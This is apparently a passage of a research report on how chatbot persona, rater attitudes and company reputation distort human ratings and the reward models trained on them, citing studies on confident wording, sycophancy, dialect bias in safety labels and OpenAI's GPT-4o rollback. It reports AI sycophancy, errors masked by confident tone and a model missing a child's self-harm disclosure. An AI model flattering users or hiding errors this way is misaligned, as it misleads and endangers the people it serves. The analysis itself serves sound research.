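Many people stay with a chatbot because they like how it talks. Its persona, unlike the company's name, is mostly part of the answer and shows in the sympathy, jokes and confident tone. The persona's effect on a rating is therefore not always a mistake.

As a working rule, persona distorts a rating when it changes the rater's judgement of some other quality, such as accuracy or safety. For example, a rater who is asked which of two answers is more accurate might pick the friendlier one because of its tone, which is a halo effect within a single answer. Persona is part of what is rated when we ask her which answer is friendlier.

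### Three test cases

Suppose a user with a cold asks whether leftover antibiotics will help. A chatbot sympathises, wishes her a quick recovery and tells her to take them. The advice is wrong, because colds are viral and antibiotics don't work on viruses. A rater can fairly give the reply a high score for friendliness. But if its kind tone also leads him to mark it as accurate or safe, the persona has distorted those ratings.

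Another chatbot replies, "No. Antibiotics don't treat colds." If a rater gave this a low accuracy score because it sounds rude, that would be a distortion. A low helpfulness score is harder to classify. The rater may wish the reply had mentioned something that does help, which is a complaint about its content. Or he may just dislike the brusqueness, which is a fair complaint if it would discourage people from asking again.

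In the last case, a user writes that his father died a week ago and that he can't sleep. A rating that ignored warmth would leave out much of what makes a reply to him good. Safety is a separate question. If the user had hinted at suicide and the chatbot had consoled him but missed the hint, a rater moved by the reply's warmth might wrongly mark it as safe.

The rule is less useful when developers simply ask raters which answer is better, as they often do. Friendliness can make an answer better, and raters have to decide how much it counts. Someone who prefers the warm reply about antibiotics may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and cared more about the tone. To find out which happened, researchers have to ask about accuracy separately and vary the tone while keeping the facts the same.

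A model's manner can also be evidence of whether its answer is right. Readers can take "I'm not sure" as a sign that an answer may be wrong, and a rater has good reason to trust confident answers more if the model is confident mainly when it is right.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, and also collected answers without these instructions. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

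| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the models' tone became more confident, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more, so confidence was a misleading sign of accuracy in these models. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately, so the instructions did not encourage them to reward confidence.

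However, the experiment did not hold content fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' check accounts for this, but it covered only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much larger and is better evidence that confident wording hides errors.

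Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, studied something close to the curt but correct reply. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions, varying the length, quality of English and number of factual errors. Crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that resembles the Bradley–Terry model.

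Crowdworkers rated answers of about 100 words with major errors at 1,025 and correct answers of about 50 words at 970, so they would choose the longer, wrong answer about 58% of the time. Some errors were blatant, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Experts rated the same two kinds of answer at 892 and 1,029, so they would choose the short, correct answer about 69% of the time.

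The crowdworkers probably missed many of the errors. They were judging overall quality, so they could have noticed the errors and still preferred the extra detail, but their evaluations did not improve significantly when Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. They might have missed the errors in short answers too, so this result is weaker evidence of distortion than the experiment on confident wording.

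A newer experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), found that displayed confidence had only a small effect on how accurate people thought answers were. It paired correct and incorrect answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with indicators of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. The confidence level accounted for only about 0.7% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. A percentage may be easier to disregard than a confident voice that runs through the whole answer.

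### Warmth and human-likeness

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a model's warmth and competence separately, each at three levels. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the middle one increased perceived warmth by 1.75 points. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one also increased perceived warmth, by 1.12 points. Competence may have influenced how people judged warmth, or a competent reply may really be kinder. A chatbot that fails to address someone's problem can seem not to care about it.

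There is less evidence that warmth makes people accept wrong answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that warmth subtly and indirectly nudges people to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot had answered correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. If warmth increases trust, it should help users of an accurate chatbot and harm users of an inaccurate one. But trust in that study may reflect other differences between people, such as how much they already knew.

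Comparing a warm model with a cold one is a poor way to tell whether persona distorts ratings, because the two may also differ in accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. A rater who considers a warm model less accurate than a cold one may therefore be right. A better experiment would present the same facts in both tones.

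Users may not notice that a chatbot is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and half reported no difference between them. One participant put a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem to the less sycophantic chatbot, which disagreed. The participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. The participant was judging the chatbot's content, though wrongly, and might well have given a better score to a chatbot that agreed.

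Models can also learn to sound more human. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained a model to show more of the traits that distinguish human conversation from AI conversation, such as brief, casual replies. Then 69 people playing doctors talked to pairs of chatbots playing patients and chose the more human-like chatbot in each pair. The trained model had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the same model before training and 34% for GPT-4o-mini.

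Hasan and colleagues asked about human-likeness, so under the rule there is no distortion here. They did not ask whether the more human-like chatbot also seemed more accurate. It might have, because Nahar and colleagues found that people rated bad arguments more generously when the arguments were labeled as human-written. A reader who mistakes a chatty AI answer for a person's might be equally generous.

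### What did people rate when they rated GPT-5?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some users had come to see GPT-4o as a friend. No in-product ratings from those weeks appear to be public, so evidence of what they would have measured comes from users' posts and separate tests.

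*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and objected to its manner. This user judged personality separately from intelligence, so the complaint is not a distortion. Other users called GPT-5 less creative or less reliable, and one commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that it sometimes contradicted itself. These criticisms could be accurate, or dislike of GPT-5's persona could have affected how users judged its other qualities.

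Lai argues that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. If protesters' ratings resembled their posts, a low score for GPT-5 could have reflected their opinion of either the model or the company.

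GPT-5 also had real faults. OpenAI announced that its system for switching between models had failed for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Ethan Mollick complained that the name "GPT-5" covered both one of the best available models and one of the worst (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two people who rated GPT-5 may therefore have rated models of very different quality. OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer in response to the protests, so the persona changed during those weeks too.

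Scale AI's rankings, which are based on users' votes, are evidence that some of the dissatisfaction was with the answers. GPT-5 often lost to other models, and users ranked it higher when set to do less reasoning. Anger about GPT-4o can't easily explain the second result, because it should have affected GPT-5 equally at every setting.

Blind comparisons can show how people react to the two personas when the models' names are hidden. Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on topics such as sensitive life advice. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if the conversations were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The evaluators also marked GPT-4o as sycophantic 9% of the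 time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

On a public blind-voting site, a slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*. The site's creator told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could easily tell them apart. But VentureBeat describes GPT-4o's style as warmer and more expansive, so the instruction that hid the source probably also removed part of the persona that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

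Neither test found a preference nearly as strong as the protesters'. Most blind raters probably had not used GPT-4o for long, while the protesters may have been a minority with unusually strong attachments. Testing devoted users would be more informative, though they might recognise GPT-4o immediately.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models in 14 emotional scenarios, and an LLM judge scored the replies. Average empathy scores were 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini scored higher on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on avoiding unsuitable advice (9.28 against 9.70).

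Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their experiment can't establish that, since no users took part and GPT-5-mini is not the full GPT-5. They also instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in the models' usual manner. Still, one scenario shows why comfort and safety need separate ratings. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. A user rating GPT-4o for how comforting it felt could easily have overlooked its poor crisis detection.

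### Can raters recognise a model by its manner?

A familiar style can reveal the source of an unlabelled answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) warns that users who sense that a reply came from Claude may be relying on superficial cues or a shared stereotype. It proposes removing the branding and familiar phrases, then testing whether people can still recognise Claude across different tasks.

Software can recognise a model's writing very accurately. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. General-purpose models can now do much the same without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and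 Google, though it rarely named the exact model. It associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives.

People seem to be much worse at this. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers who built the classifier were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart, compared with 50% for guessing. This informal result appears to be the only published measurement of how well people can identify a model, and it comes from specialists.

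More researchers have tested whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably do so with news articles. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators were right 87.6% of the time across nine languages. The texts differed, but expertise probably explains part of the gap. An annotator who reads AI answers every day may be closer to the experts than to the public, though knowing that an AI wrote something does not reveal which company made the AI.

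Blind votes can show part of a source effect even if voters recognize the models imperfectly. Suppose voters comparing two models guess correctly which is which 65% of the time, and react to their guess as they would to a visible name. The 35% of guesses that are wrong push the result in the opposite direction, which leaves 65% − 35% = 30% of the full effect. If showing the names would change the result by 10 percentage points, guessing would change it by about 3. The real figure is probably lower, since many voters won't try to guess or won't be confident when they do.

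Recognizing who wrote an answer doesn't always change its rating. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and members of the public guessed whether a therapist or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly well above chance, but doing so did not significantly affect their evaluations. For an AI's answer, a correct guess means believing that an AI wrote it, so this is a test for a source effect, though a rough one because people's opinion of an answer may have influenced their guess.

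A wrong guess about which model wrote an answer can affect its rating too. Desai and colleagues found that three leading models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. If human raters make the same mistake, their feelings about Anthropic will affect Moonshot's ratings.

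## Do safety ratings track the content or the rater's view of the speaker?

A source effect can be correct in safety annotation. A gay man may greet a friend with a word that would be a slur if a stranger shouted it at them, and a rater who marks only the stranger's use as harmful has made no mistake. A source effect distorts the ratings when the speaker's identity doesn't affect whether the text is harmful.

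### What safety raters judge

Safety raters read a text and answer set questions about it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), raters judged whether news comments were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Questions about chatbots usually cover more topics. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters judged a chatbot's last answer in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand, and a single "yes" was enough to make the answer unsafe.

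Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, and developers typically take a majority vote, so two or three people can decide whether a text counts as harmful. DICES, by contrast, collected more than 100 ratings per conversation. Raters of social media posts often see only the text, without the author's name, photograph or earlier posts, so they have to guess who is speaking.

### When the speaker changes the right answer

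Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs, using them among themselves in a friendly or proud way. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets that contained slurs and were written by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then made more versions by substituting other slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged each version under two assumptions about its author. They marked 15.5% as harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not.

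The definition of harm accounts for much of this gap. Nine of its eleven criteria applied only to outsiders, so an insider's post counted as harmful only if it made someone fear injury or defended an oppressive system. But the annotators also considered how a slur was used. They were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted or discussed a slur, and stricter with insiders who aimed one at somebody else.

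Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked the more open question of whether moderation software should report a post as hate speech. Their 21 annotators came from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and judged 300 posts containing one of three slurs. For two of the slurs, they tended to want fewer posts reported when they assumed the author was an insider. But knowing the author's identity did not settle the question, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about what to report never exceeded 0.25.

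Both studies asked people to imagine the author, which made it obvious that the studies were about the author's identity. Ordinary raters might pay less attention to who wrote an answer.

### Telling raters who wrote a tweet

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. In one widely used dataset, the likelihood that a tweet was in this dialect correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. This could mean that the dataset happened to contain harsher tweets in the dialect, or that raters misjudged harmless ones.

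Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw the dialect as estimated by software, and a third saw the tweets with the author's likely race. No worker was in more than one group. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
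|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same, so something other than their wording must have affected the ratings.

This is the closest an annotation experiment has come to a label swap, but the instructions for both informed groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in African American English. Workers may have marked fewer tweets as offensive because they had learned what the words meant, or because the instructions suggested what the researchers wanted. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

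The labels also matched the software's best guess, so nobody saw a tweet in African American English attributed to a white author. Even without a label, workers could often have recognised the dialect, like the Italian voters who already knew whose reform they were judging.

Naming the author's race made the average rating more lenient, but it may not have that effect on every rater. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of this research, warns that such cues can reinforce annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them.

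### Do raters' attitudes predict their ratings?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured raters' beliefs instead of changing what they knew about a post's author. In one study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were in African American English, five were hostile to Black people and five contained swearing, with no overlap. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Of the 571 posts, 270 were in African American English, and some of those also contained swear words or slurs.

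Participants answered questions on seven attitudes: racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities), traditionalism, support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, empathy, altruism, and language purism (the belief that there is one correct way to use English). The group of 641 completed longer scales, and the group of 173 answered one question per attitude.

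The next table shows how these characteristics relate to ratings of African American English. A dash means no significant association, and an asterisk marks a borderline one. The figures for five posts are correlations and those for 270 posts are regression coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Rater characteristic | Five posts: offensive | Five posts: racist | 270 posts: offensive | 270 posts: racist |
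|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.09 | 0.13* | – |
| Conservative politics | – | 0.08* | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.14 | 0.11* |
| Support for free offensive speech | – | – | – | 0.22 |
| Language purism | – | – | – | – |
| Being white instead of Black | – | – | – | – |

Empathy, altruism and belief in the harm of hate speech showed no significant association either. Sap and colleagues found none for race or purism, although they had predicted that white raters and language purists would judge the dialect more harshly.

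Their summary says that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a recent review, still cites this result. The evidence for it is thin. The correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The link appeared for ratings of racism in one study, but in the other it appeared only for ratings of offensiveness and was borderline. Racist beliefs were much more strongly linked to ratings of posts hostile to Black people. People with stronger racist beliefs found those posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57.

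### Values, understanding or attitude to the speaker

A link between raters' attitudes and their ratings could have at least three explanations. Two raters may understand a post the same way but hold different values about harm, so one objects to swearing and the other doesn't. They may understand it differently because only one of them knows that a word is friendly in the author's dialect. Or they may agree on what the post means and how harmful it would usually be, but one judges it more harshly out of dislike for the apparent author. Only the third explanation involves the kind of source effect that spoils a rating.

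Raters' values plausibly explain their ratings of anti-Black posts. People who believed that hate speech does harm rated those posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.53), and people who supported the freedom to say offensive things rated them as less racist (−0.47).

Raters' values explain less about their ratings of the five posts in African American English, which contained no swearing and no hostility to Black people. One advised readers to cut people off and save the space for someone who would benefit. It is hard to think of a belief about harm that would make this racist, so a rater who called it racist had more likely misunderstood it or reacted to who they thought wrote it. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters associated the dialect with being Black and treated any reference to race as racist. But the link between raters' attitudes and their ratings was also weakest for these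 posts.

There are more associations for the 270 posts, but they are harder to interpret because some of the posts contained swearing, and traditionalists may simply have objected to the swear words. In the study of 641 people, more traditional raters also found posts with swearing more offensive when the posts were not in African American English (a correlation of 0.25).

The result for free speech is more puzzling because people who tolerate offensive speech called more of the posts in African American English racist. If they applied the same tolerance to everyone, they should have called fewer posts racist. A reaction to the speaker explains this better than a general view about harm does. However, this is only one result among many, and it did not appear in the study of 641 people.

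Neither study varied who the author appeared to be, so neither can establish that raters were reacting to the author. The 2019 experiment did vary this, but it also explained the words. Separating the two effects would require giving some raters only a glossary of unfamiliar words, others only the author's likely race, and others both. If the glossary alone lowered the ratings as much as the combination did, misunderstanding would be the likely cause.

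A rater who learns the author's race may correctly reinterpret a reclaimed slur. A cleaner test would use posts that mean the same thing whoever writes them, such as a complaint about a late bus, and assign the author's apparent race at random. If raters rated the complaint as more offensive when the author appeared to be Black, neither a misunderstanding nor a general view about complaints could explain the difference.

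Researchers could identify differences in values by asking raters to paraphrase a post. If two raters give the same paraphrase but disagree about the post's harm regardless of who they think wrote it, they probably hold different values. But some values depend on who is speaking. A rater who believes that outsiders should never use a certain word will change the rating when the author changes, without necessarily disliking anyone.

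### Raters grouped by identity or culture

Goyal and colleagues recruited three groups of American raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither. Each group rated each of 25,500 comments five times, and two-thirds of the comments mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. The differences between the groups were mostly small. The odds that raters in the "neither" group would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for LGBTQ raters, and did not differ significantly from those for African American raters. The largest gap was for threats, where the odds for the "neither" group were 0.71 times those for African American raters.

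The groups disagreed more about particular comments than these averages suggest. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity score from the African American or LGBTQ raters differed from the "neither" group's average by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. With five raters per group, chance alone would produce some gaps of this size, but it does not explain why 71% of the disputed comments mentioned one of the two communities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly.

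All three groups read the comments without any information about the comments' authors, so the experiment provides little evidence about attitudes to the speaker. Raters who belong to a community may understand an insult that others miss, or their values may lead them to take a familiar insult more seriously. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The company that recruited the raters also screened them with a test that explained their mistakes, which may have made the groups more alike.

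*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compared raters across countries, using eight safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics and location. It grouped the countries by how each country answered a worldwide survey of values. In six datasets, this grouping helped predict ratings even after accounting for the available demographics, such as age and gender. On average, though, it explained only about 5% of the variation in how strict individual raters were, and most of that variation was between people in the same cultural group. People in different countries may also read English differently or have different opinions of AI, so the result does not show that values caused the remaining differences between groups.

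### Disagreement about a chatbot's answers

Opinions of safety can differ widely even when every answer comes from the same chatbot. In DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with Google's in-house experts about 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts called an answer unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extended the approach to AI-generated images and also found much disagreement, with an agreement score of 0.24 across 31,980 sets of responses.

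Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement in DICES. They listed features of each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that predicted which combinations of features the rater would mark as unsafe. Comparing these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels showed where the rater differed from the experts.

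Some raters marked a chatbot's safe answer as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Oesterling and colleagues interpret this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters thought that changing the subject was an inadequate reply to a harmful remark, and the instructions did not clearly settle whether it was. Millennial raters tended to object when the chatbot answered a claim that the Earth is flat with friendly talk about nature, while older raters were more likely to accept this.

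Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreements between raters into misunderstood tasks, ambiguous policies and different values. They have no category for a rater's attitude to the chatbot, and such an attitude would be hard to detect with their method. Its rules can refer only to what is in the conversation, so a rater who distrusts chatbots might appear to have a strict rule against changing the subject.

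DICES can't fill this gap, because all its answers come from one source. A rater who dislikes that chatbot and always marks it down looks the same as a rater who is strict with everyone. Aroyo and colleagues also removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, which they took as a sign of careless work. This is sensible quality control, but it would also remove someone who marked every answer as unsafe in protest or because they thought nothing from the chatbot could be trusted.

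### From people's posts to chatbots' answers

The findings about tweets apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot does not belong to a community that has reclaimed a slur, so the best reason for letting the speaker affect a safety rating is usually absent, but other reasons remain. For example, a person who recommends a phone to a friend harms nobody, but DICES treats a chatbot promoting a product as a policy breach. A rater may therefore be right to apply different standards to a person and a machine, so a difference between ratings under "human" and "AI" labels does not prove bias.

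Rating differences between companies are harder to justify. A safe dose of paracetamol is safe whichever chatbot states it. The company's name is relevant in a few cases, such as when an answer recommends the company's own product. A rater who can't check an answer may also reasonably consider the company's record. But when the answer contains everything needed to judge it, a rating that changes with the company's name is distorted.

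The size of the effect in the 2019 experiment is a poor guide to how much a company's name would affect ratings. Information about dialect helped workers interpret the tweets, and the instructions told them how to use it. A company's name would rarely change what an answer means, so it would rarely change ratings in that way. Dislike could still affect the rating, and raters may feel more or less strongly about an AI company than about the author of an anonymous tweet.

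None of these experiments or datasets varied the named AI developer while keeping the answer fixed. The overall safety question from a larger part of DICES, as *SimBench* (2025) reproduces it, refers only to the "last chatbot response". PRISM, one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, records which company provided each model, but each person rated their own conversation, so the text changed along with the company. The earlier experiments on Grok, ChatGPT and the fictitious Chinese company did not collect safety ratings. A direct test could reuse the DICES conversations and randomly label each answer with one of two company names.

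## What happens to a model trained or judged on such ratings?

A model trained on ratings that contain a source effect doesn't always learn that effect. Whether it does depends on which answers the raters compared and whether anything in the text correlates with their opinion of the source.

### When the source cancels out

In the formula from the first section,

P(A beats B) = σ(qA − qB + β(mA − mB))

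the source terms cancel when both answers come from the same named company. A rater who loathes the company and one who adores it will choose A equally often, provided they agree about its quality.

Raters' attitudes toward companies do not cancel out when the answers come from different named companies. If answers A and B are equally good but these attitudes add 0.5 to the log-odds of A winning, A wins σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the votes. On the Elo scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10 ≈ 174 points, and A would appear to lead by about 87 points. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error would be only about 7 points either way, so the false lead would look secure.

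When two answers share a source, its effect on their ratings cancels out exactly only if it is the same for both. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the human label raised the ratings of fallacious comments and left those of sound ones almost unchanged, so a fallacious comment and a sound one under that label looked closer in quality than they were. Distrust of a company might likewise lower ratings more for answers that raters can't check. If it takes 0.5 from the rating of an answer that is hard to check and 0.1 from one that is easy to check, the easily checked answer gains 0.4 relative to the other, even though the same company wrote both.

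For a thumb, which has no second answer, the formula is

P(thumbs up) = σ(q + βm − s)

where s is the user's strictness. An answer with q − s = 1 gets a thumbs-up from 73% of neutral users, but from only 50% of users whose dislike of the company takes off another 1. The same applies to stars. This would do little harm if every user of a product felt the same way about the company, because all its answers would lose the same amount and the best would still score highest. But attitudes vary between users, topics and months. A low rating can then mean a worse answer or a more hostile user.

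### What a reward model can learn

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but usually not the company's name or the week's news. It therefore can't learn directly that raters dislike a company, but it can learn that they give low ratings to a stock phrase or style of refusal that the company's chatbot often uses. Software can often identify a company from its model's writing, so there are many such features to learn from.

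Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. In the simplest case, a rating depends on one feature of the text, x, and on the rater's attitude to the source, m:

rating = a + θx + βm + error

Here a is a constant and θ is what the feature is really worth to raters. A model fitted to x alone does not recover θ. If the error is unrelated to x, its estimate settles, with enough data, at

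θ + β × Cov(m, x) / Var(x)

The second part is the bias. The covariance Cov(m, x) measures how much the attitude m and the feature x rise and fall together, and the variance Var(x) measures how much the feature varies. Their ratio is the average change in attitude that goes with a one-unit increase in x.

In an invented example, raters give stars to 100 answers from each of two companies. They dislike the first company (m = −1) and like the second (m = +1), and β is 0.5 stars. The feature is a disclaimer advising the user to consult a professional, with x = 1 if the answer has one and 0 if it doesn't. The disclaimer appears in 80 of the first company's answers and 20 of the second's.

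- The average attitude is −0.6 for answers with a disclaimer and +0.6 for answers without one.
- The covariance is −0.3 and the variance is 0.25, so the ratio is −1.2.
- The bias is 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.6 stars.

If the disclaimer is really worth 0.4 stars to raters, the model will estimate its value at −0.2 stars. A developer who trained a chatbot on these scores would teach it to leave out something raters like. Raters would still dislike the first company as much as before.

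Training can also magnify a small error. Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts for each prompt, half of all drafts contain a disclaimer, and the scores differ only by a penalty for the disclaimer. If the developer keeps the draft with the highest score, that draft has a disclaimer only when all four do, which happens one time in 16, or about 6%, however small the penalty is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training with a reward model based on human ratings. It argues that other systematic errors by raters also become part of the reward model, and that the trained model may reproduce or even amplify them.

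There is good evidence that reward models pick up surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges and reported a preference of 89.5% for structured answers and 60.1% for verbose ones. It links such preferences to training data in which the preferred answers had these features more often than the rejected ones. Raters may simply have liked structure, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that any company's reputation has affected a reward model in this way.

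Attitudes unrelated to the text do less damage. If the disclaimer were equally common in both companies' answers, the covariance would be zero and the bias would disappear. The ratings would still be more scattered, so the developer would need more of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, unrelated attitudes also shrink the estimated gaps between scores. An answer with a lead of 0.4 should win 60% of votes. If attitudes add 1 to its lead for half the raters and subtract 1 for the other half, it wins 80% of votes in one group and 35% in the other, which averages 58%. The developer would estimate a lead of about 0.32, which is too small but still favours the better answer.

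Raters' attitudes can bias a model when they affect ratings on only some topics. People who distrust a company's politics may mark down its answers about elections but not its recipes. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to give low scores to text about elections. If the developer used that model to score several answers to one election question, the answers that addressed the question would all lose about the same amount, but one that changed the subject would lose less. Training on these scores could make the chatbot evasive.

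The timing of ratings can cause a similar problem. If a scandal started lowering ratings halfway through a year, in the same week that an update made the chatbot's answers shorter, the shorter answers would have lower ratings on average. A reward model trained on the whole year could then learn to favor longer answers, even if nobody minded the change in length.

### How thumbs reached ChatGPT's training

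These problems matter for in-product ratings only if developers train on them, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to apply its guidelines. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May adds that training combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

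The April update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

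OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of rating helped both to train the update and to approve it.

The episode shows that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect the behaviour of a widely used model, but it isn't an example of a source effect. A user who rewards flattery is responding to the text, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that opinions of the company affected the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

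The trial was better protected against a source effect than the training was. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to comparable groups of users. Both groups know they are using ChatGPT, so their feelings about OpenAI should be similar on average and largely cancel in the comparison. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected for training come from different users on different topics and dates, which leaves room for the biases described above.

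### When the judge is a language model

Developers also use LLM judges to rate answers, and train models on some of the ratings. Unlike an ordinary reward model, an LLM judge can be given a company's name along with the answer, and its training data includes many opinions about AI companies. It could therefore favor or penalize a company's answers even when the writing style gives no clue to their source. In a large panel of people, opposing views of a company may partly cancel out, but a single LLM judge can apply the same bias to every comparison.

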